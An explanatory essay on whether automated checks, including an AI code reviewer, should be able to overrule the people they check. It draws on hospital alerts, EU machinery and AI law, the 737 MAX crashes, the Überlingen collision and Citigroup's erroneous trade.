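# Human oversight with automated checks that can overrule the people they check

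## What it means for a check to overrule a person

Human oversight of automated systems means that people monitor a machine's work, step in and reverse it. Many organisations also use automation to inspect what their own staff do and stop it if necessary. For example, a hospital's prescribing system can block a dose, and a factory press won't run while its guard is open. A check is any automated test of a person's work or proposed action, and the operator is the person whose work it tests. The two arrangements often exist in the same organisation, and they conflict when a check's result contradicts a competent operator's judgement.

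Suppose a senior engineer at a software firm submits an urgent database change. She has checked it twice and thinks it is sound, but an AI reviewer, a language model that reads each change before it goes live, blocks it. The firm adds 1,000 changes a week to its live code, and without the reviewer 10 of them would cause a serious fault. The reviewer stops 9 of those 10, along with 50 changes that had nothing wrong with them.

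Precision is the share of a check's findings that are right, here 9 out of 59, or about 15%. Recall is the share of real faults that it finds, here 9 out of 10. For the firm, the check cuts serious faults from ten a week to one. But about five in six of its blocks are wrong, so the engineer has good reason to suspect that hers is one of the 50 false stops. She would still be foolish to ignore it, because a blocked change has a 15% chance of causing a serious fault, compared with 1% for a typical change and about 0.1% (one in 941) for a cleared one. These figures are averages over everybody's changes. Her change may be less risky than average because she is good at the job, or riskier because it is urgent database work on a Friday evening.

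### The ladder of binding force

The block's effect on her depends on how much force the firm has given it. The weakest form is the advisory flag, which the operator sees but which blocks nothing. On Friday, a comment appears beside the change, and she can merge anyway if she disagrees. AI code review mostly starts in this form. By default, Copilot, the AI reviewer on the code-hosting service GitHub, leaves a comment that does not count toward the approvals a change needs. Its reviews now include a verdict on whether the change is ready to approve, but GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that Copilot's approval counts only if administrators enable this. The UK's Ministry of Justice tells its developers to apply engineering judgement to Copilot's comments because not all of them will be relevant.

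A soft stop halts the operator until they dismiss it. Hospital software has many soft stops. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes ones that usually require only an acknowledgement, while *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* describes ones where the physician may have to give a reason. With a soft stop, the engineer on Friday would type a reason and merge a minute later.

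The firm's figures show the weakness of this rung. An engineer who dismissed every warning unread would be right 50 times out of 59, but if all her colleagues did the same, the firm would go back to having ten faults a week. People develop this habit, called alert fatigue, when most of the warnings they see are wrong or trivial. AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US federal agency for health-care quality, notes that desensitised clinicians ignore critical alerts along with meaningless ones. Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An engineer prone to it would withdraw a good change because the reviewer had flagged it.

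A hard stop is a block that the operator cannot lift alone. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for two arrangements: the software prevents the action altogether, or it lets the user proceed only if a third party overrides the alert. Under the first arrangement, the engineer's change on Friday would wait until somebody altered the check. Under the second, the engineer could proceed after finding a colleague with the authority to override the check and persuading them to do so.

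Sources use "hard" and "soft" inconsistently, which can mislead readers. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels*, from the manual of a tool that tests proposed changes against written policies, lists three settings: advisory, soft mandatory and hard mandatory. A soft mandatory policy must pass unless someone overrides it, and in one HashiCorp product only users with a special permission can do so. For everyone else, this "soft" setting is a hard stop. A hard mandatory policy gives way only if someone removes it. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* counts any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on as a hard stop, but an alert is a soft stop if the prescriber can respond to it unaided. A finding about "hard stops" in one setting may therefore concern a much weaker check than the term implies in another.

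HashiCorp also separates what a policy checks from how strictly it is enforced. The policy's writer describes the behaviour to control, and whoever installs the policy later chooses between a warning and a block. Two teams can therefore enforce the same test differently. Similarly, improving an AI reviewer doesn't settle whether it should be able to overrule people, although its precision ought to weigh heavily in that decision.

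### Rules, judgements and machines that act

The manual's own example of a policy restricts deployments to business hours. That rule would also have stopped the Friday change, whatever was in it. With a fixed rule, the engineer knows in advance what will happen, and she can only complain that the rule should have an exception. A model's verdict amounts to a prediction, right or wrong, that this particular change would cause a fault. She can dispute the evidence, rewrite the change, or run the review again and perhaps get another answer. She can also be mistaken about the facts, which is hardly possible with a rule about the time of day.

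Both kinds of check can only withhold permission, so the database stays as it was while the block stands. Other automation acts by itself, such as a monitoring system that detects a rise in errors and undoes a change that has already gone live. Machine guards do both. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation (text on EUR-Lex), the interlock on a movable guard must prevent hazardous functions from starting until the guard is closed, which withholds permission. It must also give a stop command whenever the guard is no longer closed, which interrupts a machine that is already running. The regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the testing company Intertek (2025).

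A mistaken refusal usually leaves time for an appeal, but a mistaken action may do its damage before anyone can object, so the two need separate justifications. Refusals can also cause harm. If the Friday change is meant to end an outage, every hour the check blocks it is another hour of outage. Hospitals have had the same problem, and *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions a near "hard stop" that caused clinically important delays to patients' treatment.

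A related choice is whether a check that breaks down should fail open and let work pass, or fail closed and hold it. The Machinery Regulation requires interlocking guards to fail closed, so the failure of a component must prevent the hazardous function from starting or stop it. The engineer's firm has to decide for itself what happens on evenings when the AI reviewer is offline.

### The people behind the check

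Besides the operator, a check has an owner, the person or team that may change its rules or switch it off. Someone else, or sometimes the owner, hears appeals and can allow an override, a permitted decision to proceed against the check's finding. HashiCorp's product gives these three roles separate permissions. One user runs a change, users who manage policies can edit the tests, and users with permission to override get an "Override & Continue" button when a soft mandatory policy fails.

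Once the roles are separated, much of what looks like a dispute between a person and a machine is a dispute between people. If the business-hours rule stops the engineer, she is in dispute with whoever wrote it, perhaps a platform team that wanted quieter weekends. The team considered all 1,000 changes a week when it wrote the rule, while she can see tonight's circumstances, so each has information the other lacks.

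A stop by the AI reviewer is less fully a dispute between people. The platform team decided to rely on the model's verdicts in general, accepting about 50 false stops a week, but nobody on the team has looked at her change, and the verdict on it is the model's alone. An appeal fixes this, because a colleague on call reads the change and takes a position on it. If the firm has nobody on call, the team's general decision governs her case all weekend without anyone having considered it.

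One person can hold several of the roles, and the same check may then bind her less than it binds others. An engineer with the override permission meets a soft stop where her colleagues meet a hard one. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that rules which block a merge do not, by default, apply to people with administrator rights, although the firm can extend the rules to them. The Machinery Regulation is stricter. Operators may not modify the limits of a machine's safety functions where doing so could create a hazard, so in those cases an operator cannot act as check owner, even when it would be convenient.

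Several levels of a company can also share ownership of a check. Top-level administrators can forbid Copilot's approvals or let the units below decide, and those running a single repository can limit the approvals to certain files. For example, a firm could let an AI approval count for documentation but never for the database.

A bypass differs from an override in that nobody has permitted it. The operator finds a route that the check does not cover, or interferes with the check. According to GitHub's documentation, anyone who can write to a repository can set the result of a required check, unless the owners have specified which application must supply it. Without that restriction, an engineer could mark her own change as passed. Similarly, the Machinery Regulation requires that machine guards "not be easy to by-pass".

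### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for human oversight assume that a machine does the work and a person supervises. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define the two main terms by cause and effect. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process goes ahead by default but the person can prevent, modify or override the result. They compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch.

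If an AI agent had written the Friday change, the engineer would be in the loop if the agent had to wait for her approval, and the change would not go live if she did nothing. She would be on the loop if the change went live at eight o'clock unless she vetoed it. She might see the same screen and text in both cases.

A person can be in the loop or on the loop without overseeing anything. Someone who must approve every change, and does so without reading it, is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition but exercises no meaningful oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form, liable to turn into rubber-stamping when the volume of work rises. On-the-loop control is faster but relies on vigilance, which fades. The same work adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance, and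 so notices harm to any one individual late. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all practitioners considered in-the-loop control the current default, and many expected a move to on-the-loop control as confidence in the systems grows.

The check owner fits this scheme as well. Baum and Laux allow for oversight in advance, in which people set the boundaries within which a system may act and revise them based on experience. Their example is a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for the driver to correct. A person who can adjust the sensitivity of the braking still has influence over it, but not during the emergency.

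A binding check on human work reverses the roles, so that the engineer acts and the AI reviewer can block her work. The firm also wants people to oversee the reviewer, and the person best placed to notice a mistaken block is usually the one whose work was blocked. If she may override the reviewer, she supervises the same system that checks her. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar double role for a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system and also corrects it. Baum and Laux warn that holding both roles creates conflicts of interest, and they suggest an independent overseer at another level of the organisation. The engineer's conflict is stronger than the radiologist's because she rules on an objection to her own work.

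### Why the two demands conflict

Policy on AI generally asks that people be able to overrule machines. Under the EU's AI Act, human oversight is expected to include the ability to intervene and to reverse, override or disregard a system's output, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). When an automated check blocks a person's action, the block is itself an output, and if it is a hard stop with no route of appeal, the person cannot disregard it.

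Many safety measures, however, work only because the person at the controls cannot overrule them. Engineers thought all nine of the faulty changes that the AI reviewer catches each week were fit to submit. If they can override the reviewer whenever they are confident, they will do so in most of those nine cases, as well as in the 50 where they are right. The firm should therefore want engineers to have this power if a second look, after the warning, lets them tell the nine faulty changes from the 50 sound ones. If they simply reaffirm what they believed before, the power to override undoes the check.

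European machinery law makes both demands. It requires an emergency stop that works at all times and in every operating mode, but gives people no matching right to start a press with the guard open. In self-driving machinery, the control system must carry out its safety functions even when a remote supervisor has ordered an action. The two demands are compatible because stopping a machine is nearly always safer than letting it run. Where that is true, people can have unrestricted power to stop the machine and restricted power to run it, and the conflict mostly disappears. It is not true of the Friday change if the database is already failing, because blocking the change then prolongs the danger, and the engineer needs the power to proceed to end it.

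## The case for giving the person the last word

The outage on Friday evening is the easiest case for letting the engineer overrule the AI reviewer. The broader argument for human authority treats her situation as typical:

1. The person knows things that the check cannot see.
2. Checks fail outside the conditions their designers planned for, often without notice.
3. Whoever answers for an outcome must be able to change it.
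4. So the person must be able to overrule the check.

The claims about knowledge and failure are predictions about whether the person or the check will be right. The claim about answering for outcomes is moral, and it would still apply even if the check were usually right.

### Who knows more

The engineer may know that the database is already failing, that the only customer affected has agreed to an hour's downtime, or that the table she is changing is empty. None of this appears in the text of the change, so a reviewer that reads only the text can't take it into account. There is a similar case for giving public officials discretion. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes judges, police officers and social workers who must apply general policies to particular people, often in circumstances that no rule anticipates. Hospitals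 have had the problem too, and researchers ended the trial of the near-hard stop early because of the delays it caused.

Some checks, however, draw on more information than the person has. A prescribing system may hold a record of a drug that another clinic started last week and the patient forgot to mention. An AI reviewer can compare a change with all of the firm's code, while the engineer may know only the part she works on. People tend to be better informed about the purpose of the work and the current situation, while checks tend to have better information on records and past cases.

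An override is therefore easiest to justify when the engineer can name a fact that the reviewer didn't have, such as that the table is empty, which a colleague can confirm in a minute. "I've checked it twice" is a weaker reason, because the engineers who wrote the nine faulty changes had presumably checked theirs too.

If the same missing fact keeps coming up, it may be better to give the check that fact. Green argues this about algorithms that leave out something a decision depends on. He thinks the agency should add the missing factor or stop using the algorithm, rather than count on people to correct for it case by case.

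### Failure without notice

An automated check will often carry on as usual in a situation its designers didn't expect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that an automated system will hand unusual cases over to a person. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may not stop and refer the case to a person unless its designers have built in a way to do so. One of the EDPS's examples is a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky.

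The Boeing 737 MAX is a much more thoroughly investigated case. Its MCAS software (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing 181 passengers and eight crew, according to World of Aviation (2019). MCAS had relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, known as the angle of attack. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* recounts that Indonesia's accident investigators found that the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down in response. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar malfunction, killing all 157 people on board.

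The Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the accident, and the reliance on one sensor was only one of them. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes their definition of a contributing factor, which covers anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe.

The crews had a procedure for overriding MCAS. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both investigations, examined why it didn't save them. The magazine Aerospace America reported from the NTSB's findings that the combination of alerts and indications in the cockpit didn't prompt the pilots to carry out the procedure immediately. Their responses didn't match those assumed in the aircraft's safety assessment. The NTSB noted that guidance from the FAA, the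 US aviation regulator, let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts affect a pilot's response.

A presentation published by SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute, lists further findings. The crew manuals and training contained no information about MCAS. MCAS activated repeatedly, and alerts and calls with air traffic control added to a workload that the crew couldn't manage. Boeing later redesigned how MCAS uses the sensors.

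The MCAS crashes are strong evidence for the premise that automation fails without proper notice outside its designers' assumptions. They offer little support for the premise about knowledge, because the crews knew too little about MCAS. They also count against any simple reading of the conclusion that the person should have the last word, since the pilots could overrule the software but lacked the information to do so in time. The EDPS, which also cites the crashes, blames them partly on overreliance on automation, although by its own account the pilots distrusted MCAS. The official findings about missing information and mistaken design assumptions explain the crashes better.

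MCAS also acted on its own, and a mistaken nose-down command endangers an aircraft within seconds, so pilots need an immediate override more than most office workers do.

People also fail in unusual conditions, often the same ones in which automated checks fail. The malfunction that wrongly triggered MCAS came with a burst of alerts that overloaded the crew. A person is a good backup for a check only if the two tend to fail on different occasions. The EDPS quotes the researcher M. C. Elish, who writes that people do badly when they have to jump into an emergency at the last minute. Mitchell and colleagues describe a slower version of the problem, in which people supervising a capable system gradually lose the skills and awareness needed to take over.

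This worry applies less when a check blocks someone's own work. An engineer who has just written a change has the details in mind, and the block usually gives her time to think. The worry applies again if an AI agent wrote the change and she only submitted it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on developers who have become mentally distant from the code they must review, and such developers are poorly placed to dispute a check's result.

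### Who answers for the outcome

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines a person as morally responsible for something if and only if she has the power to affect it, knows enough about the decision she faces, and can choose any course open to her and follow it through. By this definition, an engineer who cannot lift the block isn't responsible for the extra hours of outage it causes. A firm that blames her for them treats her unfairly.

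The premise is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The firm could give the engineer the power to overrule the check, or it could move the responsibility from her to the platform team, which chose a hard stop and could have chosen something weaker. Either arrangement gives the same party both power and responsibility. The definition also allows shared responsibility, so the engineer could answer for the quality of her change while the platform team answers for the hours lost. A defender of binding checks would add that the team's rule is a human decision, made in advance.

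Moving responsibility to someone else works only if they answer for the result. If the platform team never hears about an outage that its rule prolonged, nobody answers for that outage.

Green's research suggests that organisations are often tempted by a third arrangement, in which leaders choose the system and front-line staff take the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. The officers were easy to blame because they had been free to disregard the match. A formal power to overrule can therefore serve the organisation more than the operator.

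### What Article 14 requires

EU law makes part of this case a legal duty for providers of AI systems classed as high-risk. The current text of the AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stop the system safely, and to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

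The article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements, including risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. The article's stated aims don't include the operator's dignity or convenience, so an override power that people mostly used to let dangerous work through would serve the article badly.

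The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before an organisation acts on an identification, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. That exception could cover the kind of use that went wrong in Detroit. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the person operating the system.

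This rule restrains people as much as it restrains the machine. An official who is convinced that the match is right still can't act until a second person agrees. The Act's most demanding form of oversight therefore lets neither person decide alone to act, though either can prevent action.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including biometrics and workforce management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards appear, so companies shouldn't plan on a further delay.

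A hard stop on an employee's own work will usually not conflict with Article 14, because an AI code reviewer is unlikely to be a high-risk system. A system can be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, but according to the 2026 regulation, AI intended solely for the non-safety side of quality control doesn't qualify. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The workplace uses listed there include recruitment, employee monitoring, performance evaluation, promotion, task allocation and termination, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A firm that uses the reviewer only to test code is probably outside that list, but using the reviewer's blocks to rate its engineers might bring it within the list.

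Even for a high-risk check, Article 14 gives the power to disregard an output to the person assigned to oversee the system, who need not be the operator it blocks. If a colleague on call can lift the block, the firm still has an overseer with the required power, even if the engineer can't override the check. The difficulty arises when nobody can lift the block in a particular case. The platform team could switch off the whole reviewer, which might count as deciding not to use it, but that would also remove the protection from every other change.

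How a court would treat such a check is uncertain. Overseers must be given these powers only where "appropriate and proportionate", and Sterz and colleagues observe that the choice and form of the measures will depend on the individual case. They expect that courts will have to work out what effective oversight means.

### When the power exists only on paper

The argument for human authority depends on the person being able to tell when the check is wrong. None of its premises establishes this, even if people do know more, checks do fail, and responsibility does require power.

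We can use the software firm's figures to calculate how well an engineer must tell mistaken blocks from correct ones. Suppose that a serious fault costs the firm 20 times as much as a false stop, and that engineers override a share *s* of the 50 mistaken blocks and a share *f* of the nine correct ones. Measured in false stops, their overrides save 50 × *s* and cost 9 × 20 × *f*, or 180 × *f*. The firm gains from these overrides only if *s* is more than 3.6 times *f*. Engineers who override 90% of the mistaken blocks must therefore override fewer than 25% of the correct ones. If they override every block, the firm loses.

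Green's main finding is that policymakers assume, without evidence, this kind of discernment. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by what they require.

| What the policy requires | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No important decision by "solely" automated means, or extra protections for people subject to one | 20 | A token human signature is enough to escape the rule |
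| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | People with discretion tend to use it badly |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual components either don't help or are very hard to achieve |

He set these against research on how people work with algorithms. Some people defer too much, as when police in London judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. People also override algorithms in the wrong cases. Judges in several US jurisdictions often detained defendants whom a risk tool had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining the algorithm's output didn't reliably help, and sometimes led people to trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

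Some of the judges' overrides may have been sound, because the scores leave out things a judge has to weigh. A racial gap between people with equal scores is much harder to defend this way. Green also reports one encouraging result, from a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

The evidence applies only loosely to the engineer. The judges were assessing forecasts about strangers and couldn't test them before deciding, whereas she knows the code and can run her change against a copy of the database. But she would like her score to be wrong, while the judges had no personal stake in theirs being wrong. Green's review gives the firm good reason not to assume that its engineers' overrides are accurate, but it can't show that they are inaccurate.

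As a remedy, he proposes that an agency justify in writing both the algorithm and any human oversight of it, with evidence that the oversight works, and that the public review this justification before the agency may use the system. He calls this institutional oversight. A private firm does not have this public review, but it can record every override, count the faults that follow, and estimate *s* and *f*.

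The EDPS explains in more detail why people don't use the power they have. It describes twelve mistaken assumptions, each with a case: two about the technology, seven about how people and systems interact, and three about how people behave. They include the beliefs that operators have real authority, know what to do, and have the means to intervene. In one case, Poland's job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

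Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. They had the last word on paper, but their managers gave them strong reasons not to use it. An engineer would be in the same position if she could override an automated check but expected a reprimand each time she did, because in practice the check would be final.

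### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues propose a way to tell real power from nominal power. They define an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three are the elements of moral responsibility. Her intentions are fitting if she wants to reduce the risk and gives due weight to other people's interests.

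The engineer has causal power if her override actually releases the change. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an organisation that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. She has epistemic access when she can see why the reviewer objected and understands what will happen if she proceeds. She would lack self-control if she were too exhausted to concentrate late on a Friday night. Her intentions would be unfitting if she cared more about finishing than about whether the change was safe.

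The conditions can conflict. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to explain themselves may make people more careful, but that a person who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand to avoid the trouble. They also don't specify how much of each condition is enough, because this varies with the setting. The definition works better as a list of things to look for than as a pass-or-fail test for an organisation.

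Sterz and colleagues reached the conditions by argument, and later empirical work addresses them only in part. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) compares them with guidance drawn from co-design workshops and finds that the two largely agree. This agreement shows that the conditions are plausible to people thinking about the job, but not that meeting them prevents harm.

*Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Taking away people's causal power may therefore also reduce how much they feel they know. If the same happens at work, engineers who can never overrule the reviewer may come to feel that faults are the reviewer's responsibility. But the experiment measured how people saw their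 own part in a crash, not how many crashes a better-placed overseer would prevent.

In an experiment closer to actual decisions, which the EDPS describes, the EU's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals make choices in recruitment and lending, some with recommendations from an AI system and some without. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. Being free to disagree with the system didn't lead them to correct its bias. Similarly, an engineer whose bonus depends on how many changes she ships would probably use her override to ship them.

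## The case for letting a check bind the person

If the engineer is likely to use an override mainly to ship her own work, the firm can refuse to give her one. The argument for refusing doesn't assume that machines have better judgement than people in general:

1. People overrule checks most when they are under pressure, which is also when their judgement is worst.
2. People dismiss a check from habit if dismissing it is easy.
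3. A rule that people set in advance is also human authority, exercised by people who were calmer and had more time.
4. So some checks should bind the people they check.

If the first two premises are right, a person's power to overrule a check is often of little use when it is needed. The third premise is a reply to the objection that a hard stop puts a machine in charge. The conclusion applies only to some checks, because each premise holds only in some settings.

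### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 freighter near Überlingen, Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision from the flight recorders.

Both aircraft carried TCAS (international rules use the broader name ACAS), a collision avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and announces "traffic" when one comes too close. If a collision still threatens, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken command to climb or descend. Two TCAS units coordinate, so if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend". TCAS didn't fly either aircraft, so whether it bound the pilots depended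 on their rules and training.

The aircraft were at the same height on crossing paths. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and he was busy with a delayed Airbus on another frequency. He noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly, and their captain orders a descent |
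| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing's captain starts down about two seconds later |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the command to climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot points this out too |

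The Tupolev's captain was an instructor and the company's chief pilot. The copilot who spoke up was sitting behind the others and had no duties on that flight. The investigators concluded that the captain, under pressure from two urgent and contradictory instructions, had made an instant, authoritarian decision that nobody revisited. The controller spoke only seven seconds before the TCAS instruction, and the investigators thought the crew would have followed TCAS if he hadn't spoken first.

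This fits the premise about pressure, though imperfectly. The captain was obeying a controller, whose instructions normally bind pilots, rather than backing his own judgement against a machine, and the investigators found his decision understandable from his perspective. A single crash also can't show how often pressure leads people to overrule a check.

The collision is better evidence that a check can know more than the people it checks. At night the crews couldn't judge each other's height by eye, and neither could know what the other had been told to do. The controller's radar picture refreshed about every 12 seconds, while TCAS recalculated every second. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. The investigators accepted that in principle the final decision belongs to the pilot, but said that he "has no better basis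 for his decision than TCAS can give".

### Which instruction came first

The international rules, set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, were inconsistent. The rules of the air left the pilot in command responsible for taking whatever action would best avert a collision, including manoeuvres based on a TCAS advisory. Under the operating procedures, nothing in them was to stop pilots from using "their best judgement and full authority". But a technical annex required pilots to avoid manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory.

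Controllers also had a rule not to try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reported following an advisory. The rule depended on the controller receiving that report, and the Boeing crew's report didn't get through.

The clearest answer was in training guidance from 1997, which stated that a pilot who receives conflicting instructions should follow the advisory. Two months after the crash, ICAO quoted this guidance in a letter to governments, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), and explained that controllers may not know an advisory exists. ICAO had therefore settled which instruction took precedence before the crash, but only in guidance for trainers, while the procedures that pilots flew by left the choice to them.

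The Tupolev's manual was no clearer, since it prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory but also described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions. According to DW's *Contradictions in flight rules put passengers at risk*, published the week after the crash, European officials insisted that pilots had to obey the onboard system, while Russian officials said their pilots were expected to consider both instructions and then decide.

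ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes an earlier near miss of the same kind. Two large jets almost collided over Japan in January 2001 after a controller's instruction conflicted with an advisory and a crew manoeuvred against the advisory. The Japanese investigators published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen.

ICAO then rewrote its operating procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots may never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. The procedures also give alerts about stalling, windshear and nearby ground precedence over TCAS.

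One reason for this strictness, separate from pilots' competence, is that each TCAS unit picks its command on the assumption that the other crew will obey. A crew that ignores its advisory therefore reduces the other aircraft's protection, and ICAO warned in its training material that this can leave the other crew worse off than if the first aircraft had carried no TCAS. The Boeing's crew followed its advisory and died because the other crew didn't. When people's safety depends on predicting each other's actions, there is a case for binding all of them, even if some would occasionally do better on their own.

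The new rule alone hasn't made crews obey. IFALPA's *Follow the TCAS RA?* (2021), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation, reports a study in which Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of Europe. In the first analysis, crews followed only 38% of advisories correctly and flew in the opposite direction on 34%. A second analysis, with a less rigid method, still found that crews hadn't followed 45% correctly.

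Radar tracks don't show why a crew deviated. Some crews may have had the other aircraft in sight, and others may have responded in the right direction but too weakly. Even so, pilots had been under explicit orders to follow advisories for well over a decade, so a written rule is much weaker than a mechanism that enforces compliance.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field, which created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in the UK's financial markets, describes how each of the bank's controls responded.

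| Control in the order system | Limit | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | Soft | Could not show a value because market data was missing; the trader overrode it |
| Value of each order in the basket | $50 million | Soft | The trader overrode it |
| Each order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | 30% | Soft | The trader overrode it |
| Value of each order in the basket | $2 billion | Hard | With the limit below, stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
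| Number of shares in each order | 200 million | Hard | With the limit above, stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Value of the whole basket | None in London | Hard | New York had had this block since 2013 |

The soft and hard warnings appeared in one pop-up with 711 lines, 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator that oversees the soundness of banks, 65 of the 711 were hard blocks. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override. A second box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

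Further controls in the bank's trading algorithm suspended most of what was left of the order, but the algorithm had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it, and the bank lost $48 million.

Habit doesn't fully explain this, because the FCA notice also describes a coincidence. The trader checked the size of the basket before sending it. Because a data feed was down, the field the trader looked at multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of minus one and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see. Someone who has just confirmed the number has a reason, though a bad one, to assume that the warnings are trivial.

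The trader's response to the confirmation box is harder to excuse. The box showed the true value of the remaining orders, more than 3,000 times the intended trade, and a person who had read it would surely have stopped. Both notices could fault the design without establishing what the trader was thinking, because the system let anyone dismiss hundreds of warnings without seeing them.

The missing hard block is the best evidence in the case. The FCA concluded that a limit on the value of the whole basket would have cancelled every order. New York's limit was $4 billion, nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell and less than a hundredth of what the trader entered. Because the gap between those two amounts is so wide, a limit set within it can stop a catastrophic typing error without blocking normal trades. London adopted the same limit eleven days after the incident.

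The hard stops were binding but inadequate, because their limits were so high that 44% of the basket's value got past them. One of them limited individual orders to $2 billion, which the bank cut to $250 million within days.

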